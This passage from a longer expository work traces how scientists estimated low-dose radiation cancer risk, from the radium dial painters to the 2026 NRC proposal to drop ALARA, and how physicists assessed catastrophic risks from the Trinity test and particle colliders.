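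Radiation burns distracted people from the cancers that appeared later. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and experimenters were reporting burns within months. In 1902 a German doctor described a skin cancer on the hand of an X-ray technician. Even so, the first international limit for workers, in 1934, was based on the dose that reddens skin. It allowed 0.2 röntgen a day, which adds up to about half a sievert over a working year, ten times the present American limit. Like Midgley's tests on guinea pigs, this standard checked for the wrong harm, since a worker whose skin never reddened could still develop cancer.

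### The dial painters

From about 1917, American companies hired young women to paint watch and instrument dials with luminous radium paint. The women shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores it in the bones. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years, so the exposure continued for life even if a woman left the factory after a few months.

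In the early 1920s, some of the painters lost teeth and their jawbones decayed. Theodore Blum, a New York dentist, described a case of "radium jaw" in 1924. A year later Harrison Martland, a medical examiner in New Jersey, measured radioactivity in the bodies of sick and dead workers and traced their illness to the paint. He reported bone cancers in 1929, and new cases were still appearing forty or more years after the women first used the paint.

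This harm was unusually easy to trace. The women had worked in a few known factories, and bone cancer is so rare that a handful of cases among them stood out. Physicists could also measure the radium in a living woman's body and estimate the dose to her skeleton decades after the exposure.

These measurements are still used in the debate about low doses. In 1994 the physicist Robert Rowland reviewed 2,383 people with measured radium in their bodies, many of them dial workers. All 64 bone cancers had occurred among the 264 people whose skeletons had received more than 10 grays, and none among the other 2,119. This pattern suggests a threshold, but it is also consistent with a small risk at lower doses. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 2,119 people rules out only an average risk above about 1 in 700. The group was too small to reveal a risk of 1 in 5,000, which would matter a great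 deal if millions of people shared it.

### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Researchers could not irradiate a city to study the effects on its people. The main source of knowledge about radiation and cancer became the survivors of the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. An American commission in Japan identified them with the help of the national census of October 1950, and its Life Span Study begins from that date. The study covers about 120,000 people. Roughly 94,000 were in one of the two cities when the bombs fell, and the rest were away.

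The researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where the person had been and what had stood between them and the explosion. Because a few hundred metres made a large difference to the dose, the researchers could compare people from the same city who had similar diets and hospitals but had received very different doses.

Within a few years of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, local doctors noticed unusually many cases of leukaemia, and the excess peaked in the early 1950s. A clear excess of solid cancers, such as those of the stomach, lung and breast, emerged only around 1960 and has lasted throughout the survivors' lives. If the study had ended in 1955, its investigators would have concluded that radiation causes leukaemia but few other cancers.

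The excess of solid cancers was also harder to detect. Of 204 leukaemia deaths among exposed survivors up to 2000, radiation probably caused about 94. Researchers attributed about 850 of the 17,448 solid cancers recorded between 1958 and 1998 to the bombs. Radiation caused far more solid cancers than leukaemias, but it accounted for only about a twentieth of all the solid cancers recorded.

The study's findings depend heavily on the people who received high doses. Mossman (2012), in *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection*, notes that over 85 percent of the subjects received less than 200 mSv, and that the excess of cancers among them was within random error. If nobody had received more, he argues, the study would have given little reason to regard cancer as the main effect. He thinks doctors would still have learned of the cancer risk from animal experiments and from patients who developed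 second cancers after radiotherapy.

### Fallout and the test ban

Between 1945 and 1980 governments exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. Fallout could immediately sicken people near the tests. In 1954 an American explosion in the Pacific, much larger than its designers had predicted, made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. Large explosions also threw radioactive material into the stratosphere, and winds carried it around the globe.

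For most people the resulting dose was tiny, peaking in 1963 at little more than 0.1 mSv a year, about 5 percent of the natural background. But everybody received some of it, so researchers had no unexposed population, though they could compare regions with more and less rain, or children born before and after the big tests.

Critics of nuclear testing had to infer the risks of fallout from the effects of higher doses. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis compared leukaemia rates among bomb survivors, radiologists and two groups of patients who had received X-ray treatment. He found that the risk rose roughly in proportion to dose, with no sign of a safe level, and applied the same proportion to fallout. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission replied that nobody had observed harm at doses as low as those from fallout. This was true, but it did not count against Lewis, because nobody would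 have observed the harm even if he was right.

The exposure was easier to measure. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of about 29 years, is chemically similar to calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's growing bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began to collect milk teeth, which record the strontium in a child's diet around the time of birth. By 1970 they had collected about 320,000. Children born in 1963 had roughly fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

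In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had given them other reasons to agree, so how much the evidence of fallout in children's teeth contributed is a matter of opinion. But the governments had acted on measured exposure and the harm inferred from it, before any resulting cancers had been measured.

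In 2006, Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, three specialists connected with the US National Cancer Institute, estimated that external radiation from fallout would eventually cause about 22,000 cancers among Americans alive in 1952, who could expect about 60 million cancers from all causes. With numbers that large, other influences on cancer rates obscure the increase more than chance does. Smoking alone changed American cancer rates by far more than 0.04 percent, and there was no comparable population without fallout to measure against.

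### Eight billion mice

Researchers can leave half of their laboratory animals unexposed for comparison, but detecting the effect of a low dose of radiation can take an impractical number of animals. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, calculated that number from experiments in which 30 röntgens of X-rays doubled the natural mutation rate of mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirem (1.5 mSv) raises the rate by 0.5 percent. This dose was close to the 170 millirem or so a year that official bodies then accepted for the general population. Weinberg wrote that detecting the increase with 95 percent confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

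Weinberg did not print his calculation, but the following reconstruction uses a standard formula and reproduces his result. Suppose researchers irradiate one group of *n* mice and leave another *n* untreated. Let *p* be the share of untreated mice with a new mutation and *r* the relative rise that radiation causes.

1. The untreated group should contain about *pn* mutants and the irradiated group *pn*(1 + *r*), so the expected difference is *prn*.
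2. Chance shifts each count by about √(*pn*), and the difference between the two counts by about √(2*pn*).
3. The difference stands out from chance if it is *z* times as large as this scatter, so *prn* = *z*√(2*pn*). For 95 percent confidence in a test that looks only for a rise, *z* is 1.645.
4. Solving for the group size gives *n* = 2*z*²/(*pr*²).

With *r* = 0.005, each group must contain about 216,000 mutants. In experiments at Oak Ridge, William Russell and his colleagues had found that about one untreated mouse in 19,000 had a new visible mutation in one of seven chosen genes. At that rate, each group would need 4.1 billion mice to contain enough mutants, or about 8 billion mice altogether.

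The match is too close to be an accident. At 60 percent confidence, *z* falls to 0.253 and the formula gives 195 million mice, exactly the number Weinberg printed. For 5 rem, the dose a woman might accumulate over her childbearing years, he also gave a requirement of about 10 million mice, while the formula gives 7 million.

If anything, 8 billion animals is too few, because an experiment of that size has only an even chance of detecting the effect. The expected difference is exactly at the cut-off, so the observed difference will fall below it by chance as often as above. A 95 percent chance of detection requires four times as many animals, about 33 billion. Even then, people might respond differently from mice.

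The number is so large because the formula squares *r*. Halving the dose halves the effect and quadruples the number of mice needed. Mossman applies the same rule to human cancer and estimates that researchers would need about 10 million people to detect the effect of 10 mSv, the dose from some medical scans, and about a billion to detect the effect of 1 mSv.

Weinberg called such questions *trans-scientific*. They are questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but cannot answer. Here the obstacle is expense, as it is for estimating the chance of an extremely rare reactor accident. He also applied the word to the behaviour of individuals, which varies too much to predict exactly, and to choices between scientific goals, which depend on values. For trans-scientific questions he recommended public hearings in which each side questions the other's experts, but only after scientists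 have settled everything they can.

The limits of what science can answer can change, however. One of Weinberg's partly trans-scientific examples was whether the exhaust of supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer. Chemists later made much progress on ozone by measuring individual reactions in the laboratory. Biologists have not found a similarly direct way to predict cancer rates from breaks in DNA. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays at low doses rises with the square of the dose, which would make low doses safer than a straight-line relationship implies, but he considered this evidence only suggestive.

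### What nuclear workers have added

The best direct evidence on low doses comes from nuclear industry workers. Their employers gave them badges that recorded their exposure, so researchers know each person's dose, and death registers show what they died of. The doses are small and spread over years, which makes them much more like ordinary exposures than the sudden burst of radiation from a bomb.

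The first large international study pooled data on 407,391 workers from fifteen countries and found an excess relative risk of 0.97 per sievert, meaning that a dose of one sievert would nearly double the cancer death rate. But according to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* (2018), the result lost statistical significance when the researchers left out the Canadian workers, whose dose records were doubtful.

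Its successor, the International Nuclear Workers' Study (INWORKS), covers France, Britain and the United States. An earlier analysis of 308,297 workers found an excess relative rate of 0.47 per gray for solid cancers, according to *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* (2023). The 2023 update followed about 310,000 workers for longer. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (2024) puts the updated rate at 0.52 per gray (90 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.77). For leukaemia, excluding one common chronic form, the rate was 2.68 per gray (interval 1.13 to 4.55).

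An average worker in the study had accumulated around 20 milligrays. At that dose, an excess relative risk of 0.52 per gray means a death rate from solid cancer about 1 percent above normal. Detecting such a small effect took more than 300,000 people and decades of records. When the researchers excluded everyone with more than 100 milligrays, the estimated risk per gray roughly doubled, although the estimate became less precise.

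British data also show cancer risk rising with dose, though less steeply than in INWORKS. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 workers for an average of 32 years and found an excess relative risk of 0.28 per sievert for all cancers except leukaemia. The interval, from 0.06 to 0.53, overlaps with that of INWORKS.

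These studies are observational, and nobody assigned the workers their doses at random. The researchers also lack smoking histories for most of the workers. If those with higher doses also smoked more, the researchers would attribute some effects of tobacco to radiation. Smoking cannot explain much of the result, since the estimate is hardly lower without lung cancer, at 0.46 per gray. Another critic finds some worker studies hard to interpret because the estimates differ between groups within them. *Worker studies and their interpretation* (Richardson, Laurier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this objection. Small groups give noisy estimates, so some of these differences would occur even if the risk were the same in every group.

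Studies of nuclear workers have made it harder to maintain that doses below 100 mSv have no effect. They cannot settle the effect of 1 mSv, because the INWORKS estimate implies a rise of 0.05 percent at that dose, far too small for a study of this size to detect. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* (2022) likewise treats the shape of the dose-response curve below 100 milligrays as an open question. Because some cancers appear very late, researchers will know the full effect on these workers only when nearly all of them have died.

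### A rule for acting without the experiment

Regulators needed an estimate of the risk at low doses without waiting for an experiment on billions of mice, and the *linear no-threshold* (LNT) model provides one. Researchers measure the risk at high doses, draw a straight line from there down to zero risk at zero dose, and read off the risk at any dose in between. The model assumes that no dose is entirely safe and that half the dose carries half the risk.

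Suppose that 10 million people each receive an extra 1 mSv. A commonly used figure is a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, which gives 500 deaths. If one in five of these people would die of cancer anyway, that is about 2 million deaths. By Schillaci's rule of thumb, chance alone moves such a total by up to 2,800 in either direction in 95 cases out of 100. The statistics therefore could not show whether the radiation caused 500 deaths or, if there is a threshold for harm above 1 mSv, none.

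The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, adopted the model in 1991. The commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes this as a policy decision. Its experts had not firmly established that low doses cause cancer, but they had also seen no convincing evidence of a threshold. Companies had to keep exposures not only within the dose limits but also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), on the reasoning that every reduction in dose reduces the risk.

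Critics say this confuses a cautious assumption with a fact. *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* (2024) presents the biological case that cells respond actively to small amounts of damage and that a rise in DNA breaks does not in itself mean harm. Some go further and say low doses are beneficial. In 2021, the Commission rejected petitions based on that idea for lack of compelling evidence.

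Weinberg objected to how experts report their ignorance. In 1972 a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that 170 millirem a year for the whole population would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Science and Its Limits* (1986), Weinberg accepted the upper figure but thought the lower one should have been zero. A later committee, in 1980, admitted that it "does not know" whether about 100 millirads a year does harm. Weinberg suggested in *Science and Its Limits* that, for people with small doses, analysts of reactor accidents should report only the total dose and not convert it into a number of deaths.

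There are still good reasons to keep the straight-line model. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, notes that solid-cancer risk in the Life Span Study is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, natural variation in cancer rates hides any effect. A threshold would require cells to repair every break perfectly at low doses, or a single track of radiation to be unable to cause lasting damage, and biologists have shown neither. Mossman, who criticizes the model's regulatory costs, also warns that failing to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is zero. The model could even underestimate the risk at low doses if the steeper slope among the lowest-dose nuclear workers is real.

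The choice therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. If regulators assume a threshold and are wrong, some people die of cancers that nobody will trace to radiation. If they assume a linear risk with no threshold and are wrong, society spends money on protection it does not need, and may burn coal or forgo medical treatment for fear of radiation. Mossman concludes that more scientific debate will not settle the question and that it is a matter for public policy.

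### The American dispute since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and ALARA as part of a plan to expand nuclear power. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis".

In July of that year, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory recommended abandoning the current approach. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), they found that studies had generally not shown significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. They proposed keeping the yearly limit for workers at 50 mSv, raising the public limit fivefold to 5 mSv, and ending the duty to reduce doses below those limits. The INWORKS result is hard to reconcile with their reading of the evidence.

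The Commission published its proposal on 15 July 2026. It keeps the linear model because the Commission found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. It also rejects a fixed safe dose, citing a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. But it would delete ALARA from the regulations and instead require companies to take specified measures at specified doses below the dose limits. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) confirms that the general limits would not change, though the proposal would let some workers exceed the annual limit under a multi-year cap and allow higher public doses case by case.

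Supporters of dropping ALARA think it had become unworkable. The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared it to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, as saying that the idea was fair but that people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public.

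The Commission argues that excessive caution may do more harm than the radiation, by holding back nuclear power when data centres for artificial intelligence need more electricity. But its draft estimate of industry's savings is about $9.5 million a year. Although this excludes benefits the Commission could not quantify, it is very little for a rule supposed to be holding back an industry.

The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Public comment on the Commission's proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The radiation rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. The Commission published a different final rule under the same presidential order on 3 November, which National Law Review's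 *Navigating Nuclear* describes as a reform of licensing hearings.

### The five dates

Radiation reached people through many technologies, so a single set of dates would mislead. Radium paint and fallout make the clearest contrast.

| Event | Radium paint | Fallout from atmospheric tests |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1910s | 1945 |
| First warning | 1924–25, when workers were already ill | By the mid-1950s |
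| First detected harm | 1925 for poisoning, 1929 for bone cancer | 1954 for acute illness and 1963 for thyroid tumours, both near Pacific tests; no measured cancers from worldwide fallout |
| First binding rule | An official American limit in 1941, but only as advice | 1963, for the countries that signed the test ban |
| Expected recovery | With the deaths of the last exposed workers | No single date; strontium-90 halves every 29 years, carbon-14 every 5,700 |

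The detection lag was short for the dial painters because the doses were enormous and the disease was rare, but nobody expects ever to distinguish the cancers caused by worldwide fallout from other cancers.

Radiation is too favourable a model for one-time catastrophes because exposure differed greatly from person to person. Researchers could compare bomb survivors who were near the explosion with those farther away, and workers with high badge readings with colleagues who had low ones. They inferred almost everything they know about low doses from those comparisons. A hazard that reached everyone equally from the start would pose the same problem as fallout, but researchers would have no data from a group like the bomb survivors to help them estimate its effects.

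Radiation harm also did not spread by itself. A dial painter's radium stayed in her bones and did not multiply. People who controlled the source could stop new exposure even while past exposure kept causing cancers. Once factories stopped women from putting brushes in their mouths, new employees no longer swallowed paint that way. After the three largest nuclear powers moved their tests underground, strontium-90 in milk fell within a few years.

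## The first nuclear explosion and particle colliders

CFCs and radiation cause harm over years of use or exposure, but physicists have also had to consider technologies that might destroy life on Earth in a single event. Before the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, some wondered whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Later, before two large particle colliders began work, others wondered whether a collision could create something that would consume the planet. A trial run could not safely answer either question, because the trial itself might cause the catastrophe. Physicists relied instead on calculation and, for the colliders, on evidence from similar collisions in nature.

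### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere in 1942, when a small group of theorists at Berkeley was working out whether such a bomb was feasible. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. Normally their electric charges keep them too far apart to fuse. But a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse some of the nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air until the reaction had spread across the world.

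The fullest surviving calculation is in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which Los Alamos National Laboratory issued in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, and his earlier reasoning was probably similar. The calculation is an energy balance, because a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

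1. To estimate the gain, the three physicists assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they come close enough to touch. They credited every reaction with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of one of the more energetic reactions, and assumed that all this energy stayed where it was released.
2. To estimate the loss, they worked out how fast the hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them and how fast the electrons radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.
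3. They then compared the gain and the loss at each temperature.

The energy loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The loss was only about 1.6 times the gain just above 10 MeV, or about 100 billion degrees, which is more than a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. The heated region would also have to be large, or the fast particles would fly out before they could heat anything. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would, by the report's figures, take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger ball, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

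The strength of this argument is that its assumptions exaggerate the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists used the largest value they thought possible. If the air could not burn even at that value, the true value hardly mattered. They still allowed a "distant" possibility that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself, and thought the argument's complexity and the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable.

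Teller thought the first test had been the riskiest. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. They calculated that igniting the sea would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains.

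No known calculation produces the figure of three in a million that a popular account gives for the risk before Trinity. An energy balance gives a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. The figure comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 with Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime research in Chicago. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The figure was probably a limit that Compton had in mind, or later remembered having in mind. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, publicly dismissed the danger in 1946 and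 again in 1976.

### Castle Bravo

Nuclear weapons designers could be badly wrong about a reaction they thought they understood. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo the Largest U.S. Nuclear Explosion*, its designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen.

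The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and frees another neutron, so the bomb had much more fuel than they had counted on. This account is plausible, but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that exactly how the scientists miscalculated the yield remains classified.

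In their official history, *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) dispute part of the familiar story and report that the 15-megaton yield was "not a total surprise". The scientists running the test had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield, and the designers sent them a figure that high eleven days beforehand. The organisers used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. Their mistake, in this account, was to underestimate how much fallout would come down from the stratosphere. About 665 islanders received too much radiation, and Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached them even if the bomb had performed as predicted. One of the two worked at Los Alamos, which had designed the bomb, so their defence of the designers deserves some suspicion. But they cite the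 message with the upper limit by date and file number, and a later 7-megaton test did produce a cloud of similar height.

If they are right, Bravo supports the method used for atmospheric ignition. The yield exceeded the best estimate but stayed within an upper limit calculated for safety. No comparable limit covered the fallout. Bravo also gives an idea of how much margin such a limit needs. An error of the same size, a factor of two and a half, in the ignition calculation would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but it would have made no difference at temperatures a bomb could reach.

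### What people feared from colliders

A collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them into each other. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009 at much higher energies.

The public controversy began in 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether RHIC might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article by Eric Johnson, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, then raised another possibility that he described as speculative but respectable. Wilczek considered a disaster of that kind "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review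 the risks, and their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* covers three scenarios.

- **Black holes.** A collision might squeeze enough energy into a small space to form a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and swallow it.
- **Strangelets.** This was the possibility Wilczek had added. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Matter that also contained strange quarks might be more stable. A small negatively charged lump of it, a strangelet, would attract nuclei and convert them, until the whole planet had turned into strange matter.
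- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough disturbance might then start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.

The reviewers considered that well-established physics firmly excluded all three. But according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory soon undermined part of their case, Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders of the time could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity may become much stronger at very short distances, and a black hole may need far less energy to form. Theorists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this radiation.

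### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Collider physicists had a natural experiment that was better than anything available at Los Alamos. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay, because if such collisions could, cosmic rays would already have done so.

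Collider and cosmic-ray energies must be converted before they can be compared. In a collider, two protons meet head-on and all their energy is available to make new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. To match a collider with total energy *E*, a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about *E*²/(2*mc*²), where *mc*² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The LHC's design energy is 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), so the cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV. Such particles are rare, but the Earth is large and four and a half billion years old, so many have hit it.

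The same forward motion weakens the argument. A heavy particle made in such a collision would travel within about three metres per second of the speed of light. If it had no electric charge and hardly interacted with matter, it would pass through the Earth in a twenty-fifth of a second. In a collider, the two beams' momenta cancel, so some products could move more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second and stay trapped inside the planet. The survival of the Earth and the Moon is therefore poor evidence that slow, neutral products would be harmless.

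Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a place where slow strangelets would occur naturally. Cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and newly forming stars would absorb them. A dangerous strangelet would then blow up the star that absorbed it. They used the number of stellar explosions astronomers see to derive a risk of less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC. They conceded that an ad hoc hypothesis could evade the argument. For example, if strange matter were stable only in lumps smaller than the Earth, a star might contain one and still look normal.

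*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses the concern about black holes with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails.

1. Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep the electric charge they had at birth. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. Only black holes that lose their charge but do not evaporate could be a danger, and known physics offers no good reason for one process to work without the other.
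3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, their effect would depend on the distance at which gravity starts to behave differently. Where this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway. Where it is larger, black holes would grow faster. But then those made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars.

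White dwarfs and neutron stars are the burnt-out remains of ordinary stars, so dense that they would stop a black hole that could pass straight through the Earth. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, and their survival supports the cosmic-ray argument in the one case where the Earth's survival could not.

CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) accepted this reasoning and found no basis for concern. It also used measurements from RHIC, which had then been running for eight years, to strengthen the case against strangelets. Mangano was one of the review's five authors, so it was not an independent check on his calculation. Larger machines need a new analysis because the matching cosmic rays become rarer as the energy rises. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) analysed a proposed 100 TeV collider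 and ruled out stable black holes that carry a charge.

### Kent's criticism

The physicist Adrian Kent accepted the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets but not the numbers offered as reassurance. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the astronomical limits might not hold for strangelets. He also noted that the Brookhaven reviewers, in a revised version of their report, no longer claimed to judge what risk would be acceptable and acknowledged that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate every limit drawn from observation.

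In 2004 Kent objected that the limits were also too high to be reassuring. A risk of two in a billion per year comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years of operation, which is equivalent to 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders, and this count leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. The figure is only an upper limit, and the true risk may have been zero. But a limit this high cannot justify the experiment by itself, so the case for RHIC had to rest on theory.

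### The chance that the argument is wrong

Theory can produce much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small leaves out the possibility of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

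P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report estimates only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The sound case adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the flawed case adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had estimated 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

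Ord and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but many flawed papers are never retracted. A statistical model put the retraction rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 percent of cases. The strangelet calculation has around thirty steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step adds up to 0.3 percent.

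They look for likely flaws by asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the arithmetic is right. If the lithium-7 account is right, Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. The physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

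The other input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to justify. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. A wrong sign in a calculation about strangelets does not make strangelets dangerous, and most errors would not change the conclusion. The number therefore has to reflect how plausible the disaster seemed before anyone made the safety argument. One in a thousand looks high for a disaster that requires black holes to exist, survive, lose their charge and stay trapped, but it might be far too low for a new industrial chemical similar to ones known to be toxic.

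In "Probing the Improbable," Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how demanding a safety standard becomes when a catastrophe could kill everyone. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and recommended more analysis before the LHC went ahead.

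One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. One reply is that where no mechanism for disaster is known, dropping the pencil and holding on to it are equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That works for pencils, but it is less clear when the argument stops applying. A reasonable limit is when respectable physicists have published a mechanism for disaster, as they had for strangelets.

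Making a single argument more precise helps little once the formula's second term dominates. Adding an argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can reduce the chance that both fail, which is why Ord and colleagues praise the layered arguments in Giddings and Mangano's paper. They also recommend that one team assess a risk while another tries to prove it real. Before Trinity, secrecy limited any such criticism to people working on the bomb.

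### Why survival is weak evidence

The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that these experiments were safe. By the rule of three, fifteen safe years of the LHC rule out only a yearly risk above about 20 percent, and Trinity was a single trial.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out a further problem with relying on even the Earth's very long record, which is that observers can exist only where no such catastrophe has happened yet. Suppose that vacuum decay typically sterilised each region of the universe every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by luck, and everyone able to consider the question would live in one of them. They would all find a long, safe past, just as people on Earth do. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them. RHIC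 had been running for five years before anyone addressed this gap in the cosmic-ray argument.

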